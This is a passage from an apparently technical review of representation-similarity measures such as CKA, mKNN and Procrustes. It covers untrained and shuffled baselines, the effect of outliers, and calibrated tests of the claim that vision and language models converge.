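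In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test set to compare 50 pairs of ResNets with independent random weights. They counted how many of 50 trained pairs scored above the 95% range of the random pairs. Each trained pair consisted of an ImageNet network and a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, none of the trained pairs scored above that range with ordinary CKA, while all of them did with deconfounded CKA. From the fifth block on, none did with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really do differ, because the two datasets contain different classes.

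The preprint, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), also reports that in the last three blocks the trained pairs scored far below the random ones. Regressing out the previous layer instead of the images raised detection in the fifth block from 4% to 78% with one way of generating random networks, but lowered detection in the fourth block from 100% to 42% with another.

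#### When the regression removes too much

The regression cannot distinguish inherited similarity from learned similarity that happens to follow the pixels. Suppose two networks learn to separate outdoor from indoor scenes, and outdoor scenes are also brighter. K₀ then reflects part of what the networks learned, and the regression removes it. In the extreme case of two networks trained to reproduce their input exactly, K equals K₀, so the regression leaves no residual and the score is undefined.

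The regression can also remove too little. It assumes that the images contribute a fixed multiple of K₀, but a random network with nonlinear units may depend on the images nonlinearly. Both networks would share this dependence, and a linear fit would remove only part of it. Cui and colleagues found that adding nonlinear terms did not improve the fit, though they consider the assumption less safe in deep layers.

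Cui and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for comparisons across different kinds of input. In one test, they fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each fine-tuned model with the original on text in its own language. The two models should be less similar the more the language's text differs from English. The rank correlation with this expectation was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 for deconfounded CKA. For networks that differ only in seed or architecture and see the same dataset, they expect ordinary and deconfounded CKA to lead to similar conclusions. They also advise against the correction in some neuroscience work, where the similarity of the stimuli may be part of what a brain region represents.

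### Two language models that look less alike after training

An untrained pair of networks can score much higher than a trained pair. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B, which reads text from left to right, with the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, which reads in both directions. The next table gives the scores for their middle layers.

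| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| mKNN | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The CKA scores were computed on 24 pairs of related words or phrases, at most 48 items, and the paper does not state which CKA estimator it used. The scores therefore may not mean that training removed nearly all the similarity between the models, as they appear to.

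If the paper used plug-in CKA, chance alone could explain the untrained score. The two models have 896 and 768 units per layer, and tables of random noise of the same widths would score about 0.95 on 48 inputs. An untrained language model is close to noise because it assigns every token an independent random vector, which makes almost all words equally dissimilar. If the paper used debiased CKA, chance scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so a score of 0.81 would show a strong relation that came from the networks' inputs or design.

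The low trained score is just as hard to interpret. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes it to a few activation dimensions that are much larger than the rest in trained models. If one such dimension dominates each model, plug-in CKA is close to the squared correlation between those two dimensions, which averages 1/47, or 0.021, for unrelated data. The observed 0.013 to 0.015 is below that average, so it is no evidence of a relation, but it is also little evidence about the hundreds of smaller dimensions. The rise in mKNN suggests that training did create some shared structure in those smaller dimensions.

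Memory limits allowed the full comparison with untrained versions for only this pair of models. The result shows that an untrained baseline can be higher than a trained score, but it does not support a general claim about language models.

### Outlying inputs and dominant directions

A single input can largely determine CKA. Suppose two networks have one unit each, and both units respond to five images with −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their CKA is 1. If the second unit's response to the third image changes from 0 to 20, CKA falls to 0.03, although the other four responses still match exactly.

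An outlier can also create similarity. If one unit responds to four images with −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the other with −1, −1, 1 and 1, their CKA is zero. Adding a fifth image to which both respond with 20 raises it to 0.98.

Debiased CKA is only 0.10 in the first case. In the second, it brings the score back to about zero because the shared outlier has no other extreme input to pair with, but two shared outliers would be enough to raise it again.

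Davari and colleagues derived the general result for linear CKA. Take a representation and a copy in which a share ρ of the inputs stays in place, while all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²) · √ν

where m is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed in place, x is the activation for one input, and ν is the effective dimension of the original. Since only relative positions matter after centring, the formula also covers one input that moves away from all the rest. For an input of typical size, the limit is √ν/(n − 1), or 0.0005 for 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 25. This equals the chance baseline for a comparison with an unrelated table that has only one direction.

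They then tested this on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 training images. Moving one class away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes, drove CKA towards zero, even though one linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had a similar effect, but the image had to move much farther.

CKA can also change greatly while a network's behaviour stays almost the same. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to raise the CKA between all of its layers while keeping its outputs. The CKA scores became high, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. The retrained network had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest. Davari and colleagues advise caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many models downloaded from the internet,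 but they do not reject CKA.

Measures that use only the order of distances are much less sensitive to outliers. If one input out of n moves far away, mKNN loses that input's own neighbours and one place in each neighbour list that included it. For a typical input, this lowers the score by about 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,000 inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes other measures based on order and tests them on pairs of representations in which 98% of the points are identical. The possible drop in these measures depends only on the share of outliers, not on their distance.

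#### An untrained network that seemed to match V1

A dominant direction can also determine which of two models appears more similar to the brain. Several studies, including one by Leutenegger, had reported that untrained networks match V1, the first visual area, at least as well as trained ones. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, traced that result to a choice in preparing the data.

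Each voxel in a brain scan has its own average response, and together these averages form a profile that all images share. If this profile is not removed from the data, the correlation between two response patterns depends largely on how strongly each image activates V1 overall, which mostly depends on the image's contrast. Overall response strength affected the similarities even more in the untrained network than in the trained one, which gave the untrained network an advantage in RSA.

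In fMRI data from three people who saw 720 images, removing the profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that the untrained network would also lead in a second dataset if the profile was left in. It did so in all eight participants, with a lead of 0.116. Removing the differences in response strength from both the network and the brain data turned that lead into a deficit of 0.009.

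The trained network scored highest in both datasets when Leutenegger used regression to predict each voxel's response from a network's activations. However, a simple model that used only the brightness and contrast of each part of the image predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks. Even the trained network's score is therefore weak evidence that V1 and the network share learned features.

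### Does a score follow what a network can do?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged the measures by two requirements. A measure's value should change little when only the seed changes, and it should change clearly when a representation loses information that a classifier needs. The measures included PWCCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and sums the squared differences that remain.

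For the first requirement, they compared layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, across different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 was less similar to layer 7 of another seed than to any other layer of its own network. CKA did better: under it, layer 7 was closer to the other seed's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. The Procrustes distance could distinguish layers once they were four or five apart.

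For the second requirement, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the change in score exceeded the difference between two seeds. They also trained a linear classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the measure reacts | Classifier accuracy at that point |
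|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it weights each direction by its variance in both representations. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others each have a variance of 1. Deleting the 99 removes about half of the total variance, but CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.995. The squared Procrustes distance between them is 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 2 for representations scaled to unit norm.

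A change of seed is not always unimportant, however. Copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set designed to expose shortcuts. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured the rank correlation between differences in score and differences in accuracy:

| What varies between the language models | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
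|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, film review classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, shortcut test | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds, test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds, test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Procrustes distance always performed nearly as well as the best measure, while CKA and PWCCA each had a clear weakness. None of them predicted accuracy well on the last two tests. Results were similar for image networks. When only the seed varied, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Cui and colleagues later ran a similar test on other image networks. Regressing out the images raised CKA's correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

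In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and 14 architectures for images, text and graphs. They kept the comparison with accuracy and added a comparison with individual predictions. They also tested whether a measure can separate networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones, or networks that rely on different shortcuts. Like the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, these tests depend only on which pairs score higher than others, so a good result does not show that unrelated or untrained networks score low.

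### Matching the baseline to the claim

| Claim | Comparison needed | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The representations are related | Shuffled rows | Whether the relation comes from training or from the inputs |
| Training made the networks more alike | Untrained networks of the same design | Whether they share more than simple properties of the inputs |
| The networks share structure beyond the stimuli | Regression on the inputs' similarities, then shuffled rows | Whether the regression removed learned structure or missed inherited structure |

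The researcher has to use the same inputs, layers and estimator for the untrained networks as for the trained ones. A debiased estimator is safer, because training often lowers the effective dimension and with it the chance baseline of plug-in CKA. With plug-in CKA, untrained networks could score higher than trained ones for that reason alone.

Even with a good estimator, a trained pair that scores below an untrained pair may share learned structure. Training can replace similarities inherited from the images with new ones, and the new ones may agree less closely across networks. Comparing trained network A with network B before and after B's training can help test for this. If A is closer to the trained version of B, training has moved B towards A.

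In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarities between 22,248 images in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. After calibration with shuffled rows, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored near the bottom. The dimensions that recur across trained models are therefore unlikely to come from pixel similarity or network design alone.

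*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that its trained models were 30 to 100 times as aligned as randomly initialised ones. This is good evidence that training matters in those models, but the ratio exaggerates the effect when the untrained score is close to zero. If the score rose from 0.002 to 0.1, for example, it would be fifty times as high, but the trained models would still have little in common.

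When researchers measure similarity that the stimuli don't explain, the result depends on how they describe the inputs. Pixels are an obvious choice for images, but the V1 results suggest that local brightness and contrast should be regressed out as well. Text has no equally obvious choice. Two language models might still score as similar after shared words are regressed out, but not after sentence length and topic are.

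## Vision and language models: the convergence claim after calibration

Two untrained image networks score as similar partly because they receive the same pixels. Comparing an image network with a language model avoids this problem, because one receives a photograph and the other only its caption. If the image network still groups the photographs in the same way as the language model groups their captions, the match has to come from something the photographs and captions share. The best-known claim that models are becoming more alike relies on such comparisons.

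### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should arrive at the same representation of the world behind them. Huh and colleagues expect this mainly because fewer representations suit a network that has to solve more tasks. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best of these representations, and that training favours simple solutions.

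They also described an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. Each event in this world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under suitable conditions, its best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

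where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The right-hand side depends only on how often events coincide, which is the same for images and sentences. An image network and a language model would therefore have the same table of dot products, apart from a constant that centring removes, and their linear CKA would be 1. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that models with access to different information cannot converge completely.

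Their first experiment compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had representations more similar to one another, as measured by how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models.

The better-known experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, some trained to classify images, some to fill in hidden parts of an image, and some (the CLIP models) to match images with text. Huh and colleagues cut back the largest activations, scaled each input's activations to length 1, computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers, and reported the highest score among those pairs.

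This maximum rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict web text. CLIP models, which had learned from captions, scored higher than the other vision models, but this advantage shrank after further training on image classification alone. In a separate test on other images, longer and more detailed captions also raised the scores.

The highest score was only 0.16, which means that the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

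"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. The paper argued that CKA is too strict because it also counts the distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. It introduced CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. With all 1,024 inputs as neighbours, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA, and the trend was unclear. It became clearer as the number of neighbours was reduced. The original evidence for convergence was therefore already mostly about neighbours, although the idealised argument predicts agreement on all distances.

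### How width and depth raise the scores

Gröger and colleagues trace much of the rise of CKA with model size to the greater width and depth of larger models.

Besides raising the chance baseline of CKA, width inflates the score of models that are really related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two representations that mix a shared signal with independent noise. If the number of inputs stays fixed and the width grows, plug-in CKA approaches 1, whatever the true value. When all directions have equal variance, the expected score is approximately

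C + (1 − C) · d/(n + d)

where C is the true CKA. The layers in their study ranged from about 192 to 8,192 units. With 1,024 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, the formula gives 0.37 at the smallest width and 0.92 at the largest. Real layers have fewer effective dimensions, so their inflation is smaller, but it follows the same pattern. In two families of vision models, tested on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to exceed chance had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two layers.

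Depth increases the number of layer pairs searched for the maximum, which is M = L_A · L_B for models with L_A and L_B layers. Suppose that the chance scores all have mean μ, and that the probability of exceeding it by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of the M scores exceeds μ + t is then at most M times as large. This limit falls below 1 once t passes σ√(2 log M), so the maximum is unlikely to be much higher than that. Gröger and colleagues derive the bound

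E[maximum] ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M)

for two or more pairs. The scores do not have to be independent.

The bound grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, M. If both models go from 24 to 48 layers, M rises from 576 to 2,304, but the term added to μ increases by only about 10%. For CKA on 1,024 inputs, the variance formula for random matrices gives a standard deviation σ over shuffles of at most about 0.0014. Searching a few thousand pairs with the same baseline would then add only about 0.01 to the score.

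Depth has a larger effect when the baselines differ between layers, because the search then tends to select a layer with a high effective dimension, and a deeper model has more layers to search. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe the effect of depth as adding to the effect of width.

### Calibrating the layer maximum

Their correction measures how high the maximum would be by chance for the same two models:

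1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the real pairing of inputs, and keep the maximum T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order in all of its layers.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the new maximum.
4. Repeat the second and third steps K times, where K is usually between 200 and 500.
5. Sort T and the K shuffled maxima from lowest to highest, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
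6. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below the threshold.

For example, a maximum of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. If a wider pair of models also scores 0.30 but has a threshold of 0.28, its calibrated score is only 0.03. A score of 1 stays at 1.

Using the same order for all layers preserves the resemblance between layers of the same model. Separate orders would make the scores more independent than they are, which would usually raise the highest chance score and make the threshold too high. Recomputing the maximum is just as important, because calibrating each layer pair separately would give every pair a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold.

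If the threshold equals the chance baseline, the last step is the same rescaling that approximately links plug-in CKA to debiased CKA. For a single pair of layers, the calibrated score should therefore be close to debiased CKA, and Gröger and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 1,024 inputs. The calibration also works for any score with a known maximum, including measures for which nobody has derived a debiased version.

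Calibration also takes little compute for measures that compare tables of similarities or lists of neighbours. The tables and lists have to be computed only once, because shuffling just relabels the inputs. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, and mKNN took 52. Canonical correlations and the Procrustes distance need more compute because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

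#### What the p-value guarantees

The p-value comes from the rank of T among the shuffled maxima. Its validity depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every pairing of inputs would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Under this assumption, two unrelated models get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of inputs, any width and any distribution of activations, and also for the maximum over layers. A calibrated score above zero means the p-value is at most 0.05.

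Shuffles must be restricted when the inputs come in related groups. If a dataset contains four photographs of each of 256 buildings, a researcher testing whether two networks agree on which buildings are alike has to move each set of four as a block.

The guarantee covers false alarms but does not make the size of the calibrated score meaningful. Squaring the similarity score would leave every p-value the same, because it preserves the order of positive numbers. But the calibrated score in the example would fall from 0.125 to 0.05, since the maximum would become 0.09 and the threshold 0.04. The calibrated score also depends on the chosen significance level, although Gröger and colleagues found the same trends at 1%, 5% and 10%.

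### Tests on simulated data

Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. Raw CKA rose with the number of units per input, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The same was true for distributions with more extreme values than the normal distribution. The false positive rate was at or below the nominal 5%. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength, so the corrected method could still detect real similarity.

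A simulation tested the effect of depth using pairs of models with between 2 and 128 independent layers each and eight units per input. The highest raw CKA across layer pairs increased with the number of layers, but calibrating the maximum itself removed this increase. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum still left some inflation.

In another simulation, two independent random networks received the same random inputs, and their calibrated CKA was again zero. When the inputs are photographs, however, untrained networks can be strongly related. The random inputs presumably varied in too many independent directions for the two networks to preserve the same structure.

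### Why chance neighbour overlap does not depend on width

After a shuffle, an image's neighbours in the language model are a random selection of the other images, so the chance baseline of mKNN is k/(n − 1), or 0.0098 for k = 10 neighbours among n = 1,024 images. This baseline is the same for every pair of layers in every pair of models, because the researcher sets k regardless of layer width. Gröger and colleagues prove the formula for independently drawn inputs. Shi and colleagues use the shuffling argument to show that it holds for any fixed set of inputs, as long as ties between distances are broken fairly.

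The overlap expected by chance also varies little. For one image, the number of neighbours shared by chance follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the shared fraction has a standard deviation of 0.031. If the images were independent, the average over all 1,024 would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, and even the best of several thousand unrelated layer pairs would score only about 0.013, far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues observed. The true spread may be somewhat larger because some images appear in many lists of neighbours, but the permutation null accounts for this.

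Calibration therefore subtracts nearly the same small baseline from the mKNN score of every pair of models, so the rise in scores with model size survives almost automatically. Chance is ruled out as an explanation because the baseline is small compared with the observed scores.

### The 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the same kind of data (1,024 Wikipedia images with captions). For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's ability and the layer maximum, before and after calibration.

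| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian similarity | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes comparison covers only the four vision models of the DINOv2 family because of its computing cost.

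Gröger and colleagues conclude that width and depth explain most of the apparent convergence in measures that use all distances, but that the convergence in neighbours is real. This weakens the CKA version of the Platonic hypothesis more than it weakens the original evidence, because Huh and colleagues had relied on neighbours. The high correlation for raw CKA is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much.

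The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models, so they provide much less information than 204 independent observations. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.45 among 12 independent points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.81, so the calibrated CKA scores could have no trend or a fairly strong one. The corresponding interval for mKNN is about 0.5 to 0.95, so its trend is much better supported.

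The width baseline cannot explain why calibration removed the trend in debiased CKA, because debiased CKA already averages zero over shuffles at every width. Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend in plug-in CKA, but this argument does not apply to debiased CKA.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models were significantly related at the 5% level under both CKA and mKNN, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. The models therefore share some structure that CKA can detect, but after calibration there is little evidence that the amount increases with the language model's ability.

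#### Video

Gröger and colleagues extended the comparison to 1,024 videos with text descriptions. They used four sizes of VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos and was then trained further to recognise human actions. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with model size. mKNN rose with the ability of the language model, but the rise was clear only for the two largest video networks. With the smaller ones, a better language model raised mKNN only a little, which suggests that the weaker model of a pair limits how many neighbours the two can share.

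Image models given only the middle frame of each video showed the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap. The result therefore extends beyond Wikipedia images, but this is not a fully independent replication because the language models came from the same three families.

### A narrower hypothesis about neighbours

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, named after Aristotle's discussion of relations between things. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning that they increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other. This hypothesis is weaker, because agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse. Evidence for it is therefore compatible with the Platonic hypothesis.

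Similarity has no ground-truth scale, so they claim to have found evidence of convergence in neighbourhoods and little evidence of it elsewhere, but not to have proved either. They limit their conclusion about distances to the setting they studied and leave open why neighbourhoods would converge when distances do not. Agreement also depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues report that Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses on larger sets if k stays the same.

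#### Do the models agree on how close the neighbours are?

Gröger and colleagues argue that even where models agree locally, they agree only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far apart those neighbours are. They base this on a version of CKA with a very narrow Gaussian similarity, which gives weight only to inputs that lie extremely close together. The raw scores were near 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero, and most pairs of models were no longer significantly related.

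This is weak evidence about distances. Raw scores near 1 mean that almost every pair of different inputs had a similarity close to zero in both models, so there was very little to compare. With broader Gaussian similarities, the models were significantly related, but the scores stopped rising for the larger models.

A more direct test comes from You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They first reproduced the calibrated mKNN trend on the same kind of data, again with 204 model pairs and 500 shuffles. Then they kept the shared neighbours but gave each a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its distance:

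weight = exp( −|log(D_X / D_Y)| / t )

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in the same model. The parameter t sets how strongly the score penalises disagreement between them. If the two distances differ by 10%, a shared neighbour keeps 91% of its weight at t = 1, 39% at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01. At the same values of t, the calibrated scores fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of the unweighted ones, so the models' distances to shared neighbours typically differed by roughly 10%.

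Whether a difference of 10% is large depends on how much distances vary within each model. If all inputs are about equally far apart, even unrelated models could agree this closely. The trend in the scores is more informative than their level. The closer the agreement You and colleagues required, the less the scores rose with model size. This supports the view that larger models agree more on neighbours but not to the same extent on exact distances.

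#### Is the agreement only local?

You et al. dispute the other half of the Aristotelian hypothesis, that only local structure converges. They object that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways: mKNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA covers all inputs and takes the size of distances into account. To separate these differences, they built a measure that covers all inputs but considers only which ones are linked. For each model, it finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

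This score also rose with model size after calibration, and all 204 pairs were significantly related. You et al. conclude that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure connecting the whole set of inputs.

However, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with mKNN across the 204 pairs, so it may not measure anything different. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. In nearly all pairs, the trees also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, so some agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours. However, Shi and colleagues could not establish that agreement on these remaining links rises with model size.

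## Whether calibrating the best layer pair hides real convergence

Calibration removed most of the upward trend in CKA between vision and language models. Gröger and colleagues took this as a sign that the trend had come from the models' width and depth. Shi and colleagues object that calibration can also remove a real trend. Their objection concerns the highest score across layer pairs, where a single threshold applies to every pair.

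The chance baseline of plug-in CKA rises with effective dimension, so it differs between layer pairs. Shuffled scores stay close to this baseline, so the highest score after almost any shuffle comes from a pair with one of the highest baselines. The threshold therefore ends up just above the largest baseline in the two models, but the reported score may come from a layer pair with a much lower baseline.

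Suppose a small language model has a layer maximum of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a maximum of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.22 and (0.35 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.19. The larger model scores higher before calibration and lower afterwards.

The calibrated score equals 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score and τ is the threshold. A rising threshold therefore reverses the order only when 1 − τ shrinks by a larger proportion than 1 − s. In the example, 1 − s falls by 7% and 1 − τ by 11%. With a threshold of 0.16 for the larger model, the two calibrated scores would have been about equal.

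The same thing should not happen with mKNN, which has one baseline for all layer pairs, or with debiased CKA, whose baseline is always zero. For these measures, calibration can reorder only models whose scores are very close.

### Four families of language models

Shi and colleagues tested the argument on 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They compared the 17 vision models from Gröger and colleagues' study with four families of language models: five sizes of BLOOMZ (0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters), three of LLaMA-1 (7 to 30 billion), three of OpenLLaMA (3 to 13 billion) and seven of Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between a language model's size and the layer maximum. They then averaged these correlations over the vision models to get a trend. A trend of 1 means that the layer maximum rose at every step in size for every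 vision model.

| Family | Plug-in CKA, raw | Plug-in CKA, calibrated | Debiased CKA, raw | Debiased CKA, calibrated | mKNN, raw | mKNN, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

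Calibration changed the trends of debiased CKA and mKNN by at most 0.06, as expected from the argument. It removed or reversed the plug-in CKA trend in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the score. From the smallest to the largest BLOOMZ model, the threshold and the score both rose by 0.048. The threshold rose by 0.033 and the score by 0.014 in LLaMA-1, and by 0.022 and 0.016 in OpenLLaMA. The trend remained in Pythia, where the score rose by about 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold by 0.006.

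The claim about where the threshold lies is well supported. Shi and colleagues predicted the largest baselines for LLaMA-1, OpenLLaMA and Pythia from the effective dimensions of each model's layers, before comparing any of these models with a vision model. The thresholds were typically about 0.002 above the predicted baselines. Among the Pythia models, the predicted order of the thresholds was correct in all 307 comparisons where the predicted difference was large enough to matter.

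These measurements also confirm that the number of layer pairs hardly matters. On their project page, Gröger and colleagues give an example with two unrelated models and 128 inputs. Width adds 0.67 to the chance score and the search over layers adds another 0.16, but the 0.16 comes from a formula for an upper bound. In real models with 1,024 inputs, Shi and colleagues found that searching all layer pairs raised the average shuffled score by only 0.00006 over that of the single pair with the highest baseline.

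### Whose chance similarity the threshold removes

Gröger and colleagues could reply that calibration is supposed to remove a baseline that grows with model size, since that baseline reflects how CKA behaves on a finite sample and not any agreement between the models. If two small models have a true CKA of 0.22 and a chance baseline of 0.10, their plug-in score will be about 0.30. A larger pair with a true CKA of 0.19 and a baseline of 0.20 will score about 0.35. The plug-in score would then rise even though the true CKA falls, and calibration would correctly reverse that rise.

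This reply works if the threshold and the reported score come from the same layers, or at least from layers with similar baselines. Otherwise, calibration subtracts chance similarity that the reported score does not contain. Suppose the larger model's score of 0.35 comes from a late layer pair with a threshold of 0.10, while the threshold of 0.20 comes from the model's first layers. The score would be 0.28 when calibrated against the late pair's threshold, so the upward trend would remain.

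BLOOMZ fits this second description. In all but one of its sizes, the largest baseline belongs to the first two layers, whose effective dimension rises from 134 in the smallest model to more than 240 in the three largest. But the highest scores mostly come from the last tenth of the layers. The highest-scoring pair's own threshold stayed between 0.107 and 0.121, while the threshold for the maximum rose from 0.135 to 0.184. When Shi and colleagues subtracted the highest-scoring pair's threshold instead, the trend was 0.76. Leaving out the first half of the language model's layers also restored the trend.

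In LLaMA-1, by contrast, the largest baseline and the highest score both occur about four fifths of the way through the network or a little later. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the winning pair's own threshold was only 0.004 below the threshold for the maximum. Subtracting the winning pair's own threshold left the trend at −0.91. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the trend would stay positive if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it was −0.88. The best-scoring layers in LLaMA-1 have growing baselines themselves, so the search over layers cannot have reversed the trend.

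Debiased CKA gives a separate check because it removes each layer pair's chance similarity before the search for the best pair. Its maximum across layer pairs rose with model size in BLOOMZ (0.83) and Pythia (0.90), rose weakly in OpenLLaMA (0.38) and tended to fall in LLaMA-1 (−0.38). Calibration therefore hid an increase in BLOOMZ that a debiased estimator can detect, but the rise in plug-in CKA in LLaMA-1 was probably spurious.

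### Layers chosen in advance

Fixing the layers before looking at the scores avoids the mismatch. Shi and colleagues compared the models halfway through each network and at the last layer, and calibrated each comparison separately. The next table compares the resulting trends with those from searching all layer pairs, using plug-in CKA after calibration throughout.

| Family | Maximum, then calibrated | Each pair calibrated, then maximum | Middle layers | Last layers |
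|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | −0.85 | −0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

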